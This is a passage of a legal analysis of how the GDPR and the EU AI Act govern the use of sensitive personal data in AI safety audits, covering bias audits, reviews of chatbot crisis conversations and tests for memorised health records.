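In paragraph 16 of their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS reasoned that Article 4a regulates a use of data under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, so data protection authorities should be the first to supervise it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It runs a voluntary scheme in which companies discuss products with its staff before launch, and a provider could use this to raise its doubts about a planned audit. A company without an establishment in the EU has no lead authority and may have to deal with several national ones.

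The AI Office can examine how a provider tested a model, but it is mainly up to the data protection authorities to decide whether the provider had a valid exception to the GDPR's ban. The Digital Omnibus proposal also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems built on a model from the same provider. The EDPB and EDPS asked for clearer limits on this power and for close coordination with data protection authorities where privacy is at risk.

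The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures in each row, although smaller companies pay at most the lower figure under Article 99 of the AI Act:

| Provision | What it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 83(5) GDPR | Using sensitive data without a valid exception; breaching basic principles such as purpose limitation | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 83(4) GDPR | Failures in security, record-keeping, impact assessments or breach notification | €10 million or 2% |
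| Article 99(4) AI Act | Breaching the main duties for high-risk systems, among others | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 101 AI Act | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

Poor record-keeping normally belongs in the second row. But a provider must meet all the conditions of Article 4a "in order for such processing to occur" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). A provider that never recorded its reasons may therefore have had no valid exception, which would move the whole audit into the first row. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would rise from €600 million to €1.2 billion. If the provider met every condition but deleted the data two months late, an authority would more plausibly treat only those two months of storage as unlawful.

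It is less clear whether the AI Office could also fine a model provider under Article 101, because Article 4a grants a permission and is not among the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Authorities can also order a company to stop using or erase data, and the EDPB adopted guidelines in September 2026 on how fines relate to these powers. If the sensitive data are inside a released model, an order to withdraw the model could cost the provider more than the fine.

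## Other legal grounds for safety audits

A provider that wants to measure how often its chatbot misses suicidal crises across all its users should not count on Article 4a, because a failure that affects everybody equally is probably not a bias. The provider needs another exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, as well as a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Even a bias audit that meets every condition of Article 4a needs that lawful basis.

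### Legal obligation or legitimate interests

Article 6 of the GDPR allows a company to use personal data where necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Article 4a(2) creates no duty to look for bias, so a company cannot rely on it as that obligation. In paragraph 15 of their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS objected to the word "may" in the draft because Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR each require a clear ground. The final text provides a ground only for Article 9.

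Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. Users have no right to object to processing that a legal obligation requires, so if a provider relies on this duty, objections cannot distort its sample. But the duty justifies only the processing it requires. It may not cover audits for missed suicidal crises, because systemic risks are those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker chatbots also miss such crises. A commitment in the voluntary Code of Practice is not a legal obligation, though it helps to show what Article 55 requires.

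Like the permission, the duty may not apply before release, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Under Recital 114 of the 2024 Act, however, providers are expected to evaluate these models before first placing them on the market, which suggests that the duty does apply then.

Legitimate interests cover a wider range of audits. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping set out three conditions: the company or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Preventing a chatbot from harming its users is plainly a legitimate interest, but the balancing is harder. Auditing two thousand coded conversations on a closed system is easier to defend than searching every user's history, and Article 6 of the GDPR gives children's interests particular weight.

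The provider also has to justify reusing conversations it collected to answer users. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, the relevant factors include how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences and the safeguards in place. Making the same chatbot safer is fairly close to the original purpose, unlike testing an unrelated product.

Public bodies cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their official tasks. A government AI security institute in the EU would normally use the public-task basis instead, which requires a law that gives it the task.

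A frontier model's provider will often rely on Article 55 of the AI Act to audit for systemic risks and on legitimate interests for everything else, but neither ground lifts the ban on processing sensitive data.

### Exceptions that an audit might use

Five of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) are realistic candidates:

| Exception | What it requires | Audits it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent (a) | A free, specific and informed statement, which the person can withdraw | Experiments with participants; donated conversations |
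| Data manifestly made public (e) | The person deliberately showed the data to everybody | Tests built on authors' public posts about themselves |
| Substantial public interest (g) | EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards | Bias audits under Article 4a; others only if a law authorises them |
| Public health (i) | EU or national law with specific safeguards, especially professional secrecy | Safety monitoring of a chatbot that is a medical device |
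| Scientific research (j) | EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards | Studies with a research protocol and published methods |

Only the first two grounds can be used without a further law. In 2025, Van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed the use of sensitive data to remove bias from AI systems, and a general law on AI safety audits seems no more likely to exist.

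**Explicit consent** suits experiments best, because researchers meet the participants before collecting any data. In a persuasion study, they have to tell participants that they will record political opinions and why. They may withhold which result they expect, but hiding the study's purpose behind a vague description would undermine the consent. Consent is also harder to rely on when a company recruits its own employees, who may feel unable to refuse.

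Participants can withdraw at any time. The researchers must then stop using their data, but the earlier use remains lawful and they can keep anonymous totals.

Consent to a chatbot's general terms is not enough for a later audit, because it is neither explicit nor specific to the audit. A provider could instead add a separate checkbox to its form for reporting bad replies, where the user agrees to let auditors read the conversation. Users can consent only to the use of their own data, so if the conversation describes a sister's psychosis, the auditors should remove whatever identifies her before anybody reads it.

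The exception for **data manifestly made public** is of limited use because the CJEU reads it strictly. It can cover a politician's party membership, for example, if a tester asks a model about well-known politicians. In a 2024 case, the CJEU held that the campaigner Max Schrems had not authorised Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising by mentioning it at a public panel discussion. An auditor should therefore limit the test to facts the person published.

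The **scientific research** ground depends heavily on national law. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows the use of sensitive data without consent where the research requires it and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The researcher must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. Ireland's health research rules generally require explicit consent unless a committee waives the requirement. A study of crisis conversations without consent could therefore be lawful in Germany but need a waiver in Ireland.

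A company's tests do not all count as research, even if it has a research department. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft of changes to the GDPR, is a useful guide, though it is not law. Under its Recital 29, whether work counts as research depends on objective features such as purpose, method, ethical standards and verifiability, and the organisation's own description is not enough. Private companies can qualify. OpenAI's published study of names in ChatGPT looks much more like research than a routine pre-release check does, even if both use the same conversations.

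The **public health** exception, which refers to high standards of quality and safety for medical devices, is the natural one for health care products. If a company sells a chatbot to treat depression, the product may be a medical device, and EU law then requires the manufacturer to monitor its safety after sale. The manufacturer still has to check that this law authorises the particular use of patient data and protects professional secrecy. The developer of a general chatbot can't rely on the exception just because many people discuss their health with it.

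Two other exceptions apply to individual cases. One covers emergencies in which a person is physically or legally unable to consent. The other covers legal claims, so a provider sued over a user's self-harm may keep the conversation the court will need. Neither justifies collecting thousands of conversations in case some become relevant.

### Whether Article 55 authorises sensitive data

The most ambitious argument for using sensitive data in a general safety audit relies on Article 55 of the AI Act. On this argument, Article 55 is the kind of public-interest law that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires, so a provider may use whatever sensitive data its evaluations need.

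Much of this is right. Article 55 is EU law, and the Osborne Clarke text of the Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, which are among the most substantial public interests. It would also be strange for the legislator to require companies to find a danger but prohibit them from looking for it.

Supporters could cite *GC and Others*, in which the CJEU accepted that a search engine might keep a link to sensitive information for reasons of substantial public interest, if this was strictly necessary to protect internet users' freedom of information. The court did not require a detailed statute on search engines, and a provider could argue that Article 55 is already more specific than the legal basis the court accepted.

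The argument fails because Article 9(2)(g) also requires the law itself to be proportionate and to contain specific safeguards. Article 55 has no rules on whose data a provider may use, who may read them, whether synthetic data would suffice or when the provider must delete them. Its confidentiality rule refers to Article 78, which binds the authorities that receive information under the Act. Article 55 is therefore in a weaker position than the law the CJEU struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland*, which at least specified which data companies had to keep and for how long.

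Article 2(7) is almost as strong an objection to relying on Article 55, because its short list of provisions that may affect the GDPR includes Articles 4a and 59 but not Article 55. When the legislator wanted to authorise the use of sensitive data, it wrote a separate provision with detailed conditions.

The argument would also make Article 4a absurd for frontier models. A provider would have to meet six conditions to look for a dangerous bias but none to look for any other danger. It could also avoid the six conditions by calling the bias a systemic risk.

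The joint opinion supports the same conclusion. The EDPB and EDPS found the word "may" too unclear even in a provision written to allow the use of sensitive data, so they would be unlikely to find a clear authorisation in one that does not mention such data.

The current Code of Practice does not supply the missing safeguards, because it contains no rules for using sensitive data in evaluations. It is also voluntary, while Article 9(2)(g) requires the safeguards to be in the law. The Commission could partly address this second problem by giving the Code general validity through an implementing act.

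The argument is most likely to succeed for the duty to track and report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include death and serious harm to a person's health. A provider can test a model on invented users, but it cannot investigate a real injury without information about the injured person. A court might accept that Article 55 implies permission to use the few details that a report must contain. *GC and Others* would be a fair precedent, because the court in that case had in mind a separate decision about each link. Neither argument justifies reading 100,000 conversations to look for unreported incidents.

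Providers should therefore treat Article 55 as a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and find an exception for sensitive data elsewhere. If the legislator wants to allow sensitive data in general safety audits, it could add such audits to Article 4a under the same six conditions. A member state could also pass its own law, but one national law would do little for a company with users in 27 countries.

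### Regulatory sandboxes

Article 59 of the AI Act is narrower but much clearer. It applies in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments that a public authority sets up and supervises. In a sandbox, a company may develop, train and test certain AI systems using personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. Recital 140 of the 2024 Act links this permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, so it can cover sensitive data.

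The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several listed areas, including public safety and health. The company must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must be inadequate for that purpose. The company must keep the data in an isolated environment, watch for high risks to the people concerned, and delete the data when the company leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends. The tests must not lead to decisions that affect those people.

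Unlike Article 4a, Article 59 is not limited to bias, because the requirements for high-risk systems it refers to include risk management and accuracy. For example, a company might build a tool on a frontier model to help emergency services decide which patients to treat first. In a sandbox, the company could test the tool on real patients' messages to see how often it misses a heart attack, without comparing groups of patients.

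The developer of the underlying model could not use Article 59 for a general safety evaluation. The article covers systems, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to a model by itself. The developer of a general chatbot would also struggle to show that it built the chatbot to safeguard public health.

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI included an EU-level sandbox. The EDPB and EDPS supported the sandbox but wanted data protection authorities to help supervise it, and asked for clearer rules on which authority would be competent. The involvement of these authorities would appeal to a company that is unsure about a test, because it could raise its doubts with them before accessing the data.

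### The proposed exception for residual data

The November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would add an exception designed for AI. New Article 9(2)(k) would allow sensitive data to be present while a company develops or operates an AI system or model, on the conditions in a new Article 9(5). In the February draft from the Council of the EU, those conditions work in stages:

1. The company takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise using sensitive data.
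2. If it still finds some in its training, testing or validation data, or in the model, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it prevents the data from influencing outputs or reaching anybody else.

Retraining a large model to remove one memorised diagnosis is the sort of effort that the third stage has in mind.

The exception covers sensitive data that remain in a dataset unintentionally. Recital 33 of the draft excludes cases in which the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose of the processing, so companies must rely on the existing exceptions in those cases. Suppose an auditor compiles 50,000 forum posts about cooking, filters out posts about illness, and later finds 30 that still mention the author's diabetes. The exception could cover the collection, provided the auditor removes those 30 posts. It would not apply if the auditor had chosen posts because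 they mentioned diabetes.

In a February press release about their opinion on the proposal, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the aim of an exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data, but listed it among the changes that needed fine-tuning. They saw no need for a separate provision on legitimate interests in AI, because companies can already rely on that legal basis in some cases.

Member states kept both ideas in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position allows sensitive data in training material only if they are incidental and residual. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.

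A new Article 88bis would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make the processing automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, because its reference to Article 6(1)(f) brings in the balancing test, and this reading fits the reference better. The dispute matters less for a safety audit that uses sensitive data, since Article 88bis would supply only the lawful basis.

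The position would also add a rule that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people they describe. This might help an independent evaluator who receives coded labels and error counts. It would help much less with full conversations, whose contents often identify the writer. It would not help a processor, for whom the data would always be personal.

None of this is law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although Germany's reported objections were mainly about other matters, such as cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that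 the camps in Parliament were still far apart. Auditors should therefore not plan a 2027 audit around the exception.

### Incidental data under the present law

Until the GDPR changes, the nearest equivalent is the leeway that the EDPB's July 2026 draft on web scraping gives for incidentally collected data. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Caught in the web* that the presence of such data is not necessarily unlawful, even without an exception.

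Another firm's summary, Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, lists four conditions. The activity must resemble that of a search engine, the collection must be incidental and unintended, the data must be hard to screen out in advance, and the company must have safeguards throughout the data's life.

An auditor who builds a broad benchmark from public websites might satisfy all four conditions. The first is the hardest to meet, because a benchmark, unlike a search engine, does not help people find information. But the EDPB is willing to consider the search engine comparison for training data, which resemble a list of search results no more than a benchmark does.

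The EDPB's draft applies only to data from outside sources and expressly excludes an organisation's own data, so it does not cover the provider's own logs. A provider also knows that its users write about their health, and an audit of crisis responses selects conversations because they contain such information.

### Reviewing real users' crisis conversations

The provider of the chatbot that misses 5% of suicidal crises, with no sign that any group fares worse, can rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis. It also needs an exception to the ban on processing health data, and most of the candidates do not apply. Users have not made their conversations public, the chatbot is not a medical device, and the audit examines the health data deliberately, so they are not residual. The remaining candidates are consent and scientific research.

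Consent is more practical than it first appears, at least for a company with a very large number of users. To estimate a failure rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditors need about 460 conversations:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users per week applies, at most 1.2% of donors will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent over eight weeks. The provider would need at least 38,000 donors, and more if the same people are in crisis from week to week. If it asked ten million users, fewer than one in 250 would have to agree.

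The provider should ask a broad sample of users for consent. Inviting only people who have written about suicide would require the provider to identify them first, which already uses their health data. The provider also should not ask users during a crisis, when they are least likely to make a free and considered decision.

The two-point margin covers only chance variation in the sample. If people whose conversations went badly are less willing to donate them, the true failure rate will be higher than the estimate. The provider can compare the result with invented conversations and user complaints, but it cannot measure the gap exactly without reading the conversations of people who did not agree to donate them.

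Teenagers are the hardest group to include. Depending on the teenager's age and country, a parent may have to consent, and asking the parent could reveal what the teenager had told only the chatbot. Invented conversations, written with young people and clinicians, are usually better than real ones for this group.

The research exception could avoid self-selection if national law allows the study without consent. A university could lead the study, with a published protocol, ethical review and a program that runs on the provider's systems. The provider would still need its own exception to search and prepare the conversations. If the relevant law requires consent, or the study is really a routine product check, the provider would have to rely on donated conversations and invented users.

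This result is uncomfortable because the people who refuse may be the ones the chatbot serves worst. But the provider can't rely on Article 55 to close the gap, and it can't turn a general audit into a bias audit unless it has reason to suspect a difference between groups.

### Testing for leaks of memorised health records

Providers have a stronger argument that a leak test has a lawful basis. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data and, where appropriate, to test their security measures regularly. If a model contains personal data, its provider can cite this requirement as a legal obligation, whether or not the leak is also a systemic risk.

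Again, the duty does not come with an exception to the ban. A leak test might count as part of the original use of the data and so fall under the same exception, much as the EDPB presumes for anonymisation that is part of the same activity. This argument works if the developer trained the model on medical records under a valid exception. Records collected by accident from a website usually have no such exception, so the argument does not provide one for the test either.

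Much then depends on how the auditor searches. An auditor who prompts the model with random openings and looks for any memorised text may come across a diagnosis by accident. The reasoning in *GC and Others* gives this auditor some support, especially if a program screens the replies and saves only counts. An auditor who asks the model to complete hospital discharge letters, however, is looking for health data and can hardly call the results incidental.

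The GDPR proposal would help providers but leave some doubt about whether they may test their models for memorised sensitive data. A company that must keep memorised health data out of its model's replies has to check whether its measures work, so some testing seems implicit in Article 9(5). Yet Recital 33 of the February draft excludes processing for which sensitive data are necessary, and a search for memorised diagnoses arguably needs such data. The better reading is that the test is part of the protective measures, because the provider wants to stop using the data. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by adding a sentence to the proposal.

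Auditors can learn a good deal from texts that contain no sensitive data. A developer that knows how often certain licence agreements or recipes occur in the training data can measure how readily the model repeats a text that occurs once, ten times or a hundred times. The results indicate the risk for medical records that occur equally often, though the model may repeat records with names and dates more or less readily.

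A more direct test is to ask the model about volunteers whose medical records have appeared online after a data breach, with their explicit consent. An external evaluator can do this without access to the training data. A prompt that names a patient and her clinic may itself be health data, so the evaluator should run the model on a system that shares prompts only with parties the volunteers have agreed to.

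Sometimes a general test will still produce a stranger's medical record. The auditor should note the type of information and how the model came to reveal it, delete the text and have the provider block the reply. To check that the block works, someone has to enter the same prompt again, this time deliberately looking for the record. The safest approach is for a program to run that check once and store only whether the record appeared, and for the auditor to document why a test with invented data could not have answered the question.
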